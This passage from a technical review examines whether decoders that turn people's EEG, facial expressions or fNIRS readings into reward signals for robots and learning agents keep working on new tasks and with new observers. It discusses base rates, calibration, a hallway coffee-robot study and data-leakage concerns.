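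A high AUC does not guarantee useful labels. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but Xu and colleagues' learning method needs a yes or no for each move, which the decoder produces using a threshold set on the training data. Suppose that errors in Catch score about 0.7 and correct moves about 0.3, which puts the threshold near 0.5. If errors in Maze score about 0.45 and correct moves about 0.05, the AUC is unchanged, but the decoder labels most of the errors as correct moves.

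The decoder's accuracy also depends on the kind of mistake the agent makes. In Maze, the decoder was slightly more accurate on moves to a wrong square than on failures to move. Xu and colleagues counted 71 different wrong actions, each a combination of a position and a move. Of these, 37 were moves to a wrong square and 34 were failures to move, but nine of the ten that the decoder detected most accurately were moves to a wrong square. Within each person's data, accuracy also varied about twice as much between wrong actions as between correct ones. A decoder's accuracy on one game therefore doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on another where the agent fails in different ways. In Wobble, for instance, the cursor can move only left or right, while in Maze the agent often fails to move because it has hit a wall.

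Premise 6 depends heavily on whether the agents that learned Maze 2.25 times faster used a transferred decoder. Xu and colleagues clearly want to transfer the decoder. Labelling a training set requires knowing which moves are right, which they argue is reasonable for an easy game like Catch but not for a maze that the agent has yet to solve. They write that they train the decoder on very simple and known environments. But they don't specify which game's decoder labelled the moves in Maze when they describe the learning experiment.

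The decoding accuracy for observers 2 and 7 gives a small clue about whether the decoder was transferred. In the learning experiment, it was 71 and 78 per cent. In the analysis of individual mistakes, observers with the same numbers averaged 73 to 77 and 80 to 85 per cent. A transferred decoder would explain the lower figures in the learning experiment, but so would a different division of the data.

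If the decoder was trained on Catch, this is the only experiment discussed here in which reactions decoded by a model trained on one task helped an agent learn another, though the agent also received the game's own reward for winning. If it was trained on Maze, the researchers needed to know the right moves in advance, and the result is evidence that noisy labels can speed up learning, but not that a decoder can be reused.

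### Face models on unfamiliar robot tasks

Experiments on error detection have tested models on new people as well as new tasks. Stiber and colleagues trained their face model on people watching a robot drop a pasta box as it unpacked a crate. They then ran it live with five new people who had taught the same model of robot arm to sort pipes and joints into bins. Each person saw three rounds, each with one planned error.

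The model missed no errors in the unpacking task but about 4 of the 15 in the sorting task. The typical delay rose from 3.25 to 5.98 seconds, while false alarms fell from 0.61 to 0.40 per round. The comparison is slightly unfair to the sorting task because only the unpacking figures leave out the four people with unusual reactions.

Results varied by type of error. The model missed 2 of 5 errors where the robot dropped an object or hit a bin with it, with a delay of 2.17 seconds. It missed 1 of 5 where the robot put an object in the wrong bin or beside the bin, with a delay of 3.90 seconds, and 1 of 5 where the robot failed to pick something up, with a delay of 8.48 seconds. These delays are root mean squares, so a single slow detection can raise them a lot. With only five errors of each type, the differences could easily be chance.

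The false alarms are more informative, because in both tasks they all came from reactions to something else the robot had done, such as placing an object correctly, or from relief when it succeeded after an earlier mistake. The model detects large departures from a person's usual expression and treats them as signs of error. That may be why it works on a new task, since in most tasks people's faces change when something notable happens. But premise 6 requires the decoder to tell good events from bad ones, and this model would sometimes penalize an agent learning from it for doing well.

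The same three researchers built a more complete system in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*. They trained its face model on an existing dataset recorded during an assembly task. They then tested the system with 28 people on a different assembly task, building a bench from pipes with a robot, and on a packing task, in which the robot put food and office supplies into separate boxes. Half of the participants used the full system, and the other half used one that relied entirely on spoken reports of errors.

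The full system detects errors in two phases. In the first, either the face model or a language model flags a possible error. The language model flags remarks that could be reactions to a mistake but don't report one, such as "you missed it". If the robot is moving or has moved in the past three seconds, it pauses and the second phase begins. Otherwise, the system ignores the flag. In the second phase, a language model writes a yes-or-no question about how the task is going, without suggesting that anything is wrong. The user's answer determines whether the robot apologises and runs a programmed recovery. Users can also report an error at any time, which bypasses both phases.

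Each task had two planned errors. In assembly, the robot failed to grasp one pipe and later picked up a pipe of the wrong kind. In packing, it put a jar of nuts in the office box and stopped for seven seconds while holding some earbuds. The table lists separately each way the full system caught errors, and it counts only errors that participants said they had noticed.

| | Assembly | Packing |
|---|---|---|
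| Errors caught by the full system | 100% | 100% |
| – through the face model | 23% | 46% |
| – through a verbal reaction | 15% | 8% |
| – through the user's report | 62% | 46% |
| Average delay, full system | 8.98 s | 4.78 s |
| – face or verbal reaction | 7.70 s | 5.44 s |
| – user's report | 9.77 s | 4.04 s |
| Errors caught by the report-only system | 100% | 91.7% |
| Average delay, report-only system | 11.22 s | 6.74 s |

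The detection rate was therefore perfect mostly because people had several ways to point out an error. The face model made about a quarter of the detections in assembly and just under half in packing. It was the only detection model the researchers carried over unchanged, since they rewrote the language model's instructions for each task.

The face model contributed more in packing than in assembly, although it was trained on assembly data. A likely reason is that people had little to do during packing but watch the robot, whereas they often looked at the pipes while building the bench. For this kind of detector, how closely people watch may matter more than how much the new task resembles the old one. However, every participant did assembly first, so practice could also have contributed.

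The full system detected errors about two seconds faster than the report-only system in both tasks, partly because it could read faces and partly because people using it reported errors sooner. They reported them after 9.77 seconds instead of 11.22 in assembly, and after 4.04 instead of 6.74 in packing. Perhaps a robot that asks how things are going encourages people to speak up. In packing, detection from faces and remarks was slower on average than the users' own reports, though not significantly. The averages are hard to compare, because a detection by the face model counts only if the user has not already reported the error.

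Asking the question itself helped the robot find errors. One participant had decided not to report a mistake, doubting that the robot could fix it, but mentioned it when the robot asked. A robot that paused after every movement to ask whether anything was wrong might have caught as many errors without a camera. The study does not report the number of false alarms, so it is unclear how much the full system differs from such a robot. A fair control would ask the same questions equally often, but at random moments while the robot is moving. If the face model helps, its questions should follow real errors more often than the random ones do.

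Neither experiment involved learning a task. The second system could adjust its sensitivity, but its robot did not learn to avoid repeating its mistakes.

### Blood flow, and recordings with no observer

The least encouraging result comes from fNIRS, which measures blood flow in the brain. In the short paper *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance*, Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues (2025) recorded 25 people as they either watched or controlled an agent in three tasks: a robot arm moving a cube, a spacecraft landing between flags, and a bird flying through gaps between pipes. They trained models to tell good performance from bad in one condition, then tested them on other conditions without adjusting them. Most of the models performed poorly with both new people and new tasks.

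The paper gives no figures for these transfers. "Struggled" could mean accuracy no better than guessing or slightly above it, and slightly above might still be enough for an agent that can collect many reactions. A fuller paper by Santaniello and colleagues on the same three tasks also reports little success across conditions, but its tables give scores for new people within a condition.

The design also makes the failure hard to interpret. Each person completed only three or four of the six combinations of task and role, so a model trained on one condition and tested on another was often tested on new people as well as a new task. Isolating the effect of the task would require training and testing on the same person, as Xu and colleagues did with EEG. Poor performance also looked different across tasks. When performing badly, the robot arm moved smoothly to the wrong place or jerked and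 dropped the cube, while the spacecraft landed outside the flags or crashed. Watching a crash may involve a different mental state from watching the arm mishandle a cube, even if both count as failure.

The third ERR@HRI competition invited entrants to try transfer between its two datasets, for example by training a model on people watching failures and testing it on people predicting an outcome. To succeed, the model would have to find signs in someone's worried expectation that it had learned from other people's reactions to failure. Parreira and colleagues report no results for this part. Their own networks barely beat guessing even when trained and tested on the same dataset, so they would have had little to transfer.

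The simulated robot arms in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* and *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* learned from replayed EEG and nobody watched them, so they are not examples of transfer. The first paper reports that decoding accuracy was about the same before and during the arm's training, and takes this as a sign that the decoder can generalise from offline to online use. But the EEG came from the same set of recordings both times, so the similar accuracy is no evidence about how people would react to the new task.

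### The tests side by side

The table also includes Iturrate and colleagues' experiment with a cursor and robot arms, in which participants' earlier EEG recordings shortened calibration on a new device. Calibration still used some labelled examples from the new task, so the test was not zero-shot.

| Test | Change of task | People | Result on the new task | Did an agent learn it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
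| Cui and colleagues | Taxi game to can sorting | Same 14 | Tau of 0.70 over eight movements | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Between Catch, Maze and Wobble | Same 5 | AUC of 0.68 to 0.81 | Yes in Maze, but perhaps not with a transferred decoder |
| Stiber and colleagues | Unpacking boxes to sorting parts | 5 new | About 4 of 15 errors missed | No |
| *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* | One assembly task to another, and to packing | 14 new, with the full system | Face model caught 23% and 46% of errors | No |
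| Santaniello and colleagues | Between robot arm, spacecraft and bird | Partly the same | Most models struggled; no figures | No |
| Iturrate and colleagues | Cursor to simulated arm to real arm | Same 6 | About half the calibration trials | Test measured calibration and accuracy |
| *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* | Real robot to simulated arm | Recordings of 12 | No reactions to the new task | Yes, with replayed EEG |

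The results are hard to rank because an AUC of 0.81 for single moves can't be compared directly with a tau of 0.70 for averages over a dozen people. The EEG result is more impressive in that it concerns individual events, but the can-sorting result shows transfer between much less similar tasks. Of these tests, only those of the two face-based error detectors clearly combined new people, a new task and live use. These detectors also needed the least information from the signal, because a detector that reacts to any strong expression can find errors fairly well.

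None of these tests showed an agent learning an unfamiliar task from live reactions, using a decoder trained elsewhere and no reward from the task itself. The sorting robot would be a practical way to test this. It could begin by choosing at random among the eight movements while a new observer watched, then favour those with higher decoded scores. A second robot would do the same, but its scores would come from the recorded face of someone who had watched the first. Both robots would receive equally expressive reactions, but only the first would receive reactions to its own behaviour. If the first robot recycled more cans than the second over many observers, the difference would have to come from what the observers' faces revealed about the task.

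## Why a decoder fails on an unfamiliar task

If the sorting robot in that experiment failed to learn, its designers would need to find out why, because different causes need different repairs. Premise 6 requires the link between reaction and reward to hold on the new task, but a new task can break this link in at least five ways.

| What changes | Example | Can the reactions alone reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
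| The pace of events | One action takes 20 seconds instead of a fraction of a second | Partly, if expressions become more or less frequent |
| How often good and bad events happen | An agent errs on one move in twenty instead of one in three | Only if people still react to each event in the same way |
| The reaction to the same reward | People laugh at a dropped box instead of frowning | Only if the expression is unlike those in the training data |
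| The cause of the reaction | A joke on the observer's phone makes her smile | Rarely |
| The delay before an action pays off | A robot forgets an ingredient, and the meal tastes wrong an hour later | No |

EMPATHIC's decoder outputs an estimate for any recording, however unsuitable. Engineers could watch for changes in the recordings, but without the task's state or any known rewards, they could only count how often each expression $x$ occurs. That depends on two things at once:

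$$P(x) = \sum_r P(x \mid r)\,P(r)$$

If smiles become twice as common, the agent may be succeeding more often, which changes $P(r)$, or people may have begun to smile at failures, which changes $P(x \mid r)$. People may also be smiling because a friend walked in, a cause the formula doesn't include.

A change of pace is the easiest to handle. A robot can time its own movements without reward information, so engineers can adapt how they use the decoder. Cui and colleagues did this by averaging the decoder's output over each movement of the sorting arm.

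### When errors become rare

A decoder's alarms are less reliable on a task where errors are rarer, even if people react exactly as before. In twelve people's EEG from the Maze game, Xu and colleagues' decoder caught an average of 73 per cent of wrong moves and passed 70 per cent of correct ones. If an agent makes 300 moves and 100 are errors, the decoder catches 73 of the errors and raises false alarms on 60 of the correct moves, so about 55 per cent of its alarms are right. If only 15 of the 300 moves are errors, it catches 11 of them but raises about 86 false alarms, so only about 11 per cent of its alarms are right.

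This does little harm to an agent that compares policies by their average decoded reward, because a policy with fewer errors still causes fewer alarms. It does much more harm to an agent that treats each alarm as a proven mistake. With one error in twenty, such an agent would punish nearly eight correct moves for every wrong one.

If engineers know how often each reward occurs on the new task, they can divide out the training frequencies, as before, and multiply by the new ones:

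$$P_{\text{new}}(r \mid x) \propto P_{\text{train}}(r \mid x)\,\frac{P_{\text{new}}(r)}{P_{\text{train}}(r)}$$

Suppose that a third of the training moves were errors, and the decoder gives a 60 per cent chance that a move on the new task was wrong. If errors occur once in twenty moves on the new task, the weight for an error is 0.6 × 0.05/0.33 = 0.09, and the weight for a correct move is 0.4 × 0.95/0.67 = 0.57. The corrected chance of an error is 0.09/0.66, or about 14 per cent. An error is more likely than a correct move only if the original output exceeds about 90 per cent. The correction prevents many false alarms, but it also makes the agent ignore weak reactions to real errors.

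On a new task, however, these frequencies are unknown. The agent has to learn how often it errs, and its error rate changes as it learns. The alarm rate gives a rough estimate of the error rate. If a share $e$ of moves are errors, the decoder raises an alarm on a share $0.73e + 0.30(1-e)$ of all moves. An alarm rate of 32 per cent implies that about 5 per cent of moves are errors, but after 300 moves this estimate would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

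The calculation also assumes that the decoder still catches 73 per cent of errors. If observers reacted less to mistakes on the new task and the decoder caught only 36 per cent, an agent that erred on a third of its moves would produce the same alarm rate. The rate can't distinguish a nearly perfect agent from a poor one whose observers have stopped reacting.

In the conversations that Cao and colleagues used for the second ERR@HRI competition, only about 11 per cent of the three-second windows contained a robot error, and user corrections were rarer still. They balanced the training data by adding synthetic examples of the rarer class. Their published results imply that, in simulated live use, only about 17 per cent of the error alarms and about 8 per cent of the correction alarms were right. Cao and colleagues had already adjusted the alarm thresholds using the model's results on the test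 data, which a robot could not do on a new task because it would have no labels.

The opposite imbalance can occur too. In the third competition, run by Parreira and colleagues, 87 per cent of the clips in one dataset showed people watching failures, while in the other, viewers expected a bad outcome in slightly under half. A network trained on the first dataset could therefore be strongly biased towards "failure" when applied to the second, even if worry and dismay looked the same on camera.

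### When the same event draws another reaction

Correcting for frequencies doesn't help if the reactions themselves change. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency*, studied people watching a maze task with visual, auditory and tactile feedback. They report that error-related potentials are harder to decode when the senses receive conflicting information. The response to a mistake can therefore depend on how a task presents it. They trained a network with several branches across the different conditions, and it was more accurate than a standard EEG network. Varied training data can prepare a decoder for the kinds of variation they contain, but probably not for other kinds, such as viewers who are amused by failure.

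A short calibration could reveal such a reversal. The robot could make ten deliberate mistakes and ten correct moves while a person watched. A decoder like Xu and colleagues' should raise about seven alarms after the mistakes and three after the correct moves, or the reverse if people react the other way round on this task. Twenty events are enough to suggest the direction but too few to measure the decoder's accuracy, because the expected difference of 43 percentage points has a standard error of about 20.

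Calibration requires someone to say which moves are mistakes, a step that reusable decoders were supposed to avoid. But labeling mistakes requires much less information than specifying a full reward function. A robot's owner can confirm that dropping a plate is bad without working out the value of every other event. If the mistakes are staged, the owner may still react to them differently than to real ones, especially if the owner knows about the test.

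Some evidence suggests that calibration can help. Iturrate and colleagues roughly halved the number of trials they needed on a new device by reusing old EEG. But adapting an old model isn't always better than training a new one. *Why the face?* took facial measurements from an ordinary camera and a camera worn on the neck, trained a network on one set, then retrained its last layer on the other. On new people, the retrained networks were 62 per cent accurate for the neck camera and 57 per cent for the ordinary one, while networks trained only on measurements from the same camera reached 66 and 61 per cent. The study changed the sensor but kept the same people and videos, so a change of task could turn out differently.

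Engineers could also let the decoder abstain when a recording looks unlike its training data, for example because a phone covers half of someone's face or the lighting is unfamiliar. In *A Study on Domain Generalization for Failure Detection through Human Reactions*, Parreira, Lingaraju and colleagues (2024) tested how a decoder that always answers performs in a new setting. They showed the same 30 videos of failures and uneventful scenes to 30 people in a laboratory and 29 people online, and trained an image network on each group's faces. The networks correctly classified 89 to nearly 100 per cent of new frames from their own setting, but only 44 to 57 per cent of frames from the other.

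Most of that drop came from how the researchers had split the data, not from the change of setting. They had divided the frames at random, so the training and test sets contained almost identical images of the same people. When they put different people in the two sets, accuracy within a setting was only 48 per cent online and 55 per cent in the laboratory, while always answering "uneventful" would have scored about 58 per cent. The networks had apparently memorised images of particular people, and had little ability to classify new people's reactions even before the setting changed.

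The network trained online classified about 44 per cent of the laboratory frames correctly. It would have scored 42 per cent by calling every frame a failure, and it probably did call most of them failures. Engineers could spot such one-sided output without any labels and switch the decoder off.

Even if it can abstain, the decoder would still accept an ordinary frown at a text message, or a familiar smile that now means something else. The abstention rule also needs data on what is normal in each setting. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* mentions an earlier error detector that looked for departures from normal human interaction and needed new data for each scenario.

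Abstaining can also bias an agent's estimate of its own performance. Suppose a policy succeeds half the time, and the decoder abstains after half the failures because the facial expressions are unusually extreme. Among the remaining events, the policy appears to succeed two thirds of the time. None of the experiments described here tested an abstaining decoder.

### A coffee robot in a hallway

Robotaxi's observers sat in an isolated room with little to react to except the bus. For *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), Stiber and three colleagues put a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks. Customers ordered on a touch screen, and the arm loaded a capsule and a cup into a coffee machine, pressed the button and delivered the drink. The researchers programmed it to make occasional mistakes, such as leaving out the capsule, and it also made some unplanned ones.

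The recordings cover 49 people in 39 interactions, of which 13 involved groups of two to seven. The robot made 43 errors, and people reacted to 42 of them. Their first reaction came an average of 18.8 seconds after the error became noticeable and lasted 9.5 seconds. The delays had a standard deviation of 36.6 seconds, so a few very late reactions probably raised the average a lot. In the laboratory, people watching an arm drop a pasta box had reacted after about half a second.

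Laughter accompanied 15 of the 43 errors (35 per cent) and occurred outside errors in 13 of the 39 interactions (33 per cent). Laughter could still be a sign of an error despite these similar percentages, because the first is a share of errors and the second is a share of whole interactions. An interaction lasted nearly five and a half minutes on average, which leaves far more time for a laugh than the reaction to a single error does. If each of those 13 interactions contained just one laugh outside errors, the chance of one starting in any given ten seconds would be about 1 per cent.

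Laughter may therefore be much more common just after an error than at other times. But a robot that treated every laugh as a sign of error would raise at least 13 false alarms while catching 15 errors, so at most 54 per cent of its alarms would be right. Some other reactions occurred only with errors. People grimaced at 21 per cent of errors and stepped in to help the robot after 44 per cent. They smiled at 60 per cent of errors, but they also smiled outside errors in 62 per cent of interactions.

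Many reactions had nothing to do with the robot. People smiled at their companions, passers-by and phones. In 38 per cent of interactions, while the robot was not making an error, they used their phones for something other than filming it. Even a person alone in a quiet room moves her face for other reasons. Bremers, Pabst and colleagues (2023), in *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI*, list adjusting to light, sneezing and yawning, and advise researchers to look for correlations between facial expressions and failures without assuming that a failure caused the expression.

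Other reactions were to things the robot did correctly. Some customers thought it had made a mistake when it took two cups, but it was designed to do this to protect their hands from the heat. Three of the seven people who came back for more coffee reacted when the robot succeeded at something it had previously got wrong.

Groups gave the robot more information than people on their own, but also more irrelevant speech. They spoke an average of 69 sentences per interaction, compared with 3 for people on their own. Group members said something informative, such as what had gone wrong, for 22 of their 23 errors, while people on their own did so for 3 of 20. But groups also spoke about four irrelevant sentences a minute, compared with one every ten minutes for people on their own.

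Several observers should in principle make a decoder more reliable. If one move in twenty is an error, a single alarm from a decoder like Xu and colleagues' is right 11 per cent of the time. If two people reacted independently and both set off an alarm, the figure would rise to 24 per cent. In the hallway, however, one person's reaction often prompted another's, so a second alarm would raise the figure by less.

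### Adding context and asking questions

*Signal or 'Noise'* recommends using context to work out what a reaction refers to. For instance, a robot could check where a person is looking, or give more weight to reactions that several people share. The study did not test these ideas. However, the live detector in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* used a simple form of context by counting reactions only when the robot was moving or had just moved.

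That rule suits almost any robot, but it is crude. If an arm moves for most of an interaction, someone laughing at their phone will usually pass the check. The rule also causes problems when a robot becomes unresponsive, which was one of the coffee robot's errors. The detector starts to ignore people's faces three seconds after the robot freezes, just as they begin to realise that something is wrong.

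More specific context would solve more of these problems. If the decoder's input also showed that the coffee machine was empty, the decoder could connect a laugh during brewing with the missing capsule. But a decoder becomes less reusable as it depends more on the details of one task. A sorting robot has no capsules, so engineers would have to design new inputs and collect new training data for it.

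Bremers and colleagues suggest using social cues alongside task-specific error detectors. If engineers kept the two separate, they could reuse the face model on another robot and replace only the task model. They would still have to specify in advance what some errors on the new task look like.

Asking the person is a more general remedy, because she can say whether she was reacting to the robot and whether anything went wrong. The live detector did this, and its users generally liked the questions, even the unnecessary ones. Raising the threshold after an unnecessary question is a rough correction for rare errors, but the correction wears off as the threshold drifts back to its original level.

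Questions could become a nuisance in longer use. If one move in twenty were an error, a robot that relied on Xu and colleagues' decoder would ask about 32 questions per 100 moves, 28 or 29 of them after correct moves. The live detector's users answered questions in only one session. Some answers may also be too polite, since one participant felt uncomfortable telling the robot it had done something wrong.

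The answers could also serve as a calibration set, and the live detector's designers suggest training the face model on them. The set would contain only moments when the system had already suspected an error, so it would help the model avoid false alarms but would include no errors that people had watched with a blank face.

### When the consequences come later

The coffee robot did not recover immediately from 22 of its errors, and people reacted again to 14 of these as the consequences unfolded. In one interaction, the arm dropped a capsule on the floor, made the loading movements without it and brewed plain water. If people react when the water comes out, a decoder that uses only recent events will attribute the error to the brewing step, which the arm carried out correctly.

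The standard solution in reinforcement learning is to have the agent learn a value function. After enough repetitions, the agent can then trace a bad outcome back to an earlier action, as long as it records whether the capsule went in. This works even if the observer reacts only to the water and not to the dropped capsule.

A person watching a robot may not react to its mistakes. Bremers and colleagues describe a diary study of about 600 everyday errors. Of the errors that could be classified, people caught about 40 per cent through their consequences but only 11 per cent by noticing something about the action itself. These were the diarists' own errors, and someone watching a robot may know less about what it is trying to do than the diarists did about their own actions. A mistake without immediate consequences will often leave the watcher's face unchanged, and she may have left the room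 by the time the consequences appear.

Abstention doesn't help here, because a neutral face is the most ordinary kind of recording. Asking the person right after the action won't help either if she hasn't noticed the mistake. The robot could wait and ask about the finished result, such as whether the coffee tasted right, but the learning algorithm would then have to determine which step went wrong.

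## Differences between people and calibration to one person

A decoder can also fail on a familiar task when the person watching is new to the decoder. Premise 7 is that the link between reaction and reward holds for other people, so successes must score higher than failures on average ($p_1 > p_0$) for each person who relies on the decoder. The average across many observers can meet this condition even if the order is reversed for one person, and a robot in that person's home would learn the opposite of what they want.

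The live Robotaxi trial offers some support, because none of the ten friends had supplied training data and the bus still learned to put passengers first with seven of them. The decoder may have been unable to read the other three friends' faces, or those friends may just have watched unlucky episodes. One episode per person is not enough to tell which.

### Strength, movements and meaning

People differ in how much they react, in which movements they make and in what those movements mean. A simple model separates the three:

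$$x = b + s\,m\,r + \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is a list of measurements of a person's face, and $r$ is +1 after a good event and −1 after a bad one. The list $b$ describes her resting face, and the number $s$ is the strength of her reactions. The list $m$ gives the direction in which each measurement moves after a good event. For most Robotaxi observers, its entry would be positive for nodding, negative for lowered eyebrows and close to zero for smiling. The term $\varepsilon$ covers everything unrelated to the task.

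| Difference | Example | What could fix it | Does it need events with known rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength ($b$ and $s$) | Her eyebrows barely move | Subtracting her resting face and rescaling | No, provided that some reaction stands out from the noise |
| Movements (which entries of $m$ matter) | She presses her lips together where others frown | More varied training data, or retraining on her | Yes, unless the training data already include people like her |
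| Meaning (the signs in $m$) | She smiles when things go wrong | Retraining on her | Yes |

Customers of the hallway coffee robot varied in the movements they made. *Signal or 'Noise'* reports 13 interactions in which the robot made more than one error. In six, people disengaged, for example by looking at a phone, reading the consent form or walking away. In nine, they physically stepped in to help, so at least two interactions included both. Some people jeered or guessed what the robot would get wrong next. A decoder trained only on frowns would miss a customer who calmly walked off, and rescaling would not fix this.

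### Observers who are hard to read

Cui and colleagues' decoder beat chance across its 17 observers as a group. With a few exceptions, it did badly on the observers whom the human viewers had also found difficult.

When a network and six people fail on the same faces, those faces most likely show little, so a better model would not help much. The network had also trained on other episodes from the same observers, which gave it some chance to learn their habits. In the experiment with the dropped pasta box, two of 23 participants had no visible reaction, so people whose faces show little do exist.

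But the agreement has other possible causes. The network and the viewers both relied on what most people's expressions mean, so both would misread someone whose expressions mean something else. They may also miss the same things, since the training included marks for the seven gestures that the viewers had found useful. And an episode with few crashes gives both the network and the viewers less information.

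The direction of the errors would help separate these explanations. The decoder's rankings of the three objects should be right about as often as they are wrong if an observer's face shows nothing, but consistently reversed if her expressions have the opposite meaning. Training a model on her alone would be a better test, since success on new episodes would show that the signal was there. Three episodes per person are too few for either test.

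*Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* also raises the possibility that people may not always want to show a robot that it has made a mistake. It describes the feedback in conversations as fast and much subtler than the basic emotions that face classifiers recognise. If someone hides her annoyance out of politeness, a camera may record almost no sign of it.

### Blood flow in 25 people

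The fNIRS study by Santaniello and colleagues compares familiar and unfamiliar people in more detail than any other experiment discussed here. The analysis covers 23 of the 25 participants, who were 19 to 27 years old. At least ten people did each of the six combinations of task (robot arm, spacecraft or bird) and role (watching or controlling), and each combination lasted two to five minutes.

In the watching tasks, the agent began each episode with a nearly optimal policy and sometimes switched to bad behaviour for the rest of it. The probability of a switch was about 0.3, according to an earlier report of the study. The two-class label was "optimal" before the switch and "suboptimal" after it. A three-class label also separated mediocre behaviour from the worst. In the bird task, an episode typically counted as good if the bird cleared more than 15 pipes, mediocre if it cleared 5 to 15,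 and worst if it cleared fewer than 5.

The researchers also wanted a continuous label. Because there are often several good ways to reach a goal, they compared each action $a_t$ with the choices of ten nearly optimal policies and averaged the differences:

$$E(t) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} D\big(a_t, \pi_k(s_t)\big)$$

For the robot arm, $D$ is the ordinary distance between two movements. For the spacecraft and the bird, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. All these labels describe the agent's behaviour, so they can be wrong about the observer, who may not notice for several seconds that a landing is going badly.

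For each window of five to seven seconds, the models received 48 numbers, such as the mean and slope of each blood-flow signal. The paper reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Guessing would give 0.50 with two classes and 0.33 with three.

Models trained and tested on one person averaged 0.79 with two classes and 0.75 with three, but none could predict anything from another person's recordings. Pooled models, trained on many people and tested on other data from the same people, scored lower. The table gives their two-class scores, their scores on people left out of training, and their scores after calibration with about 20 per cent of the new person's data.

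| Task | Familiar people | New person | New person after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, watching | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Robot arm, controlling | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Spacecraft, watching | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Spacecraft, controlling | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Bird, watching | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Bird, controlling | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The paper puts the "familiar people" scores under the heading "single-subject", but its caption and discussion treat them as results of the pooled models. All of these scores are well below the single-person average of 0.79.

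Santaniello and colleagues report that calibration raised the average two-class score by 17 per cent, although the rounded scores in their table give an increase of about 13 per cent. Either way, the score rose only from chance to slightly above it. The three-class average rose by 41 per cent, from 0.29 to 0.41, which took it from below chance to a little above.

If a new person's blood-flow readings are higher than everyone else's, a model may put nearly all her windows in one class, which can lower the F1 score to well below 0.50. A score below 0.50 therefore doesn't mean that her brain responded in reverse. Rescaling her readings might correct the problem without any labels. A measure that depends only on the order of the outputs, such as the AUC, would show whether her good and bad windows still differed.

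Calibration also used very little data. A fifth of a task lasting two to five minutes is only 24 to 60 seconds of recording, and the researchers then discarded some windows to balance the classes. More data might have helped, and more interesting agents might have too, since participants described watching the spacecraft and the bird as boring.

### Overlapping windows

The score of 0.79 may be too high. A new window started every one or two seconds, so the windows overlapped heavily. If each lasted six seconds and a new one started every second, neighbouring windows shared five seconds. They also nearly always had the same label, because an agent that had begun to fail kept failing.

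Santaniello and colleagues used 60 per cent of the windows for training and the rest for validation and testing, but they don't specify whether they divided the recording by time or at random. If they divided it at random, a test window would have an 84 per cent chance ($1 - 0.4^2$) of having at least one immediate neighbour in the training set, ignoring the discarded windows. A model could then score well because the test windows closely resemble windows it was trained on.

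Huang, Wang and colleagues, at the same university, had already warned against this in *The Tufts fNIRS Mental Workload Dataset & Benchmark* (2021). They insist that test data from a session must come from a different stretch of time than the training data. Santaniello and colleagues cite that work for their training methods, so they may well have followed its advice.

The study's continuous predictions are consistent with leakage. Models that predicted $E(t)$ accounted for about 80 per cent of its variation in people seen in training. For new people, the most promising condition reached only 1 per cent, and 23 per cent after calibration with 30 per cent of the person's data. But a brain response unique to each person would produce the same pattern. The weak results after calibration also count slightly against leakage, because randomly chosen calibration windows would have overlapped the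 test windows too. Holding out whole episodes would settle the question.

fNIRS models can work despite differences between people. Huang and colleagues recorded 68 people doing a memory task at different levels of difficulty. Models trained on 64 other people were more accurate on a new person than models trained on a limited amount of that person's own data, and accuracy improved with more people. Santaniello and colleagues had far fewer people per condition, but the memory task was also easier to decode, since each level of difficulty lasted 80 seconds and the participants were working hard throughout.

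Huang and colleagues write that the signals vary so much because hair, skin, skull and brain structure differ between people, the sensor sits in a slightly different place each time, and head movements disturb it within a session. A decoder calibrated to one person may therefore need adjusting the next day.

### Error responses differ in strength

Xu and colleagues argue that error-related potentials are universal because recognising errors matters for learning and survival, and that engineers therefore need not worry about differences in what people have learned. Their results suggest that the signal's strength still varies from person to person. Across twelve people who watched the Maze game, the decoder detected 60 to 80 per cent of the agent's errors and correctly identified 56 to 85 per cent of its correct moves.

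How many reactions an agent needs depends on the gap between the alarm rates after errors and after correct moves. This gap was 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65 for the easiest person to decode and 0.60 − 0.44 = 0.16 for the hardest. Since the number of reactions needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, the agent would need about 16 times as many from the hardest person to learn with the same confidence.

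If each decoder was trained on the person it was tested on, as in the study's other comparisons, it was already calibrated to that person, and the remaining differences between people reflect weak signals, poor electrode contact or wandering attention. Xu and colleagues also found that the kind of move affected accuracy more than the person did. Average accuracy on errors had a standard deviation of 0.06 between people and 0.28 between different errors within one person, although small numbers of recordings per error would inflate the larger figure.

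The robot-arm experiment in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* seems a stronger test of premise 7, since each decoder was trained only on other people's data. But the paper gives no accuracy for any individual, and in one place it describes the decoders as trained on each person's own data. The arms also learned from replayed recordings, so their faster learning is not clear evidence that the decoders work on people whose data they weren't trained on.

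### A camera under the chin

In *Why the face?*, 30 people watched videos of failures and uneventful scenes while a webcam filmed them from the front and two infrared cameras on a neckband filmed them from below. The researchers excluded five people, including two whose large earrings disturbed the images.

A chin seen from below looks different on every person, so the system first has to learn how each wearer's face moves. Participants spent about five minutes copying movements from a video, such as raising their eyebrows, in front of a phone that measured their faces in three dimensions. NeckNet-18, a network already trained on 13 people from an earlier study, learned from these recordings to convert the chin images into 52 facial movements and three head angles. This calibration needs no rewards, because its labels are movements. It can teach the system what a raised eyebrow looks like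 on a particular person, but not whether that person raises their eyebrows when pleased or when upset.

A second network then used the movements to detect reactions to failures. It was 85 per cent accurate when trained on 5 per cent of one person's data and tested on the rest, compared with 66 per cent on new people. The webcam system reached 79 per cent in the same test, but was slightly more accurate than the network when both were trained on 45 per cent of the data.

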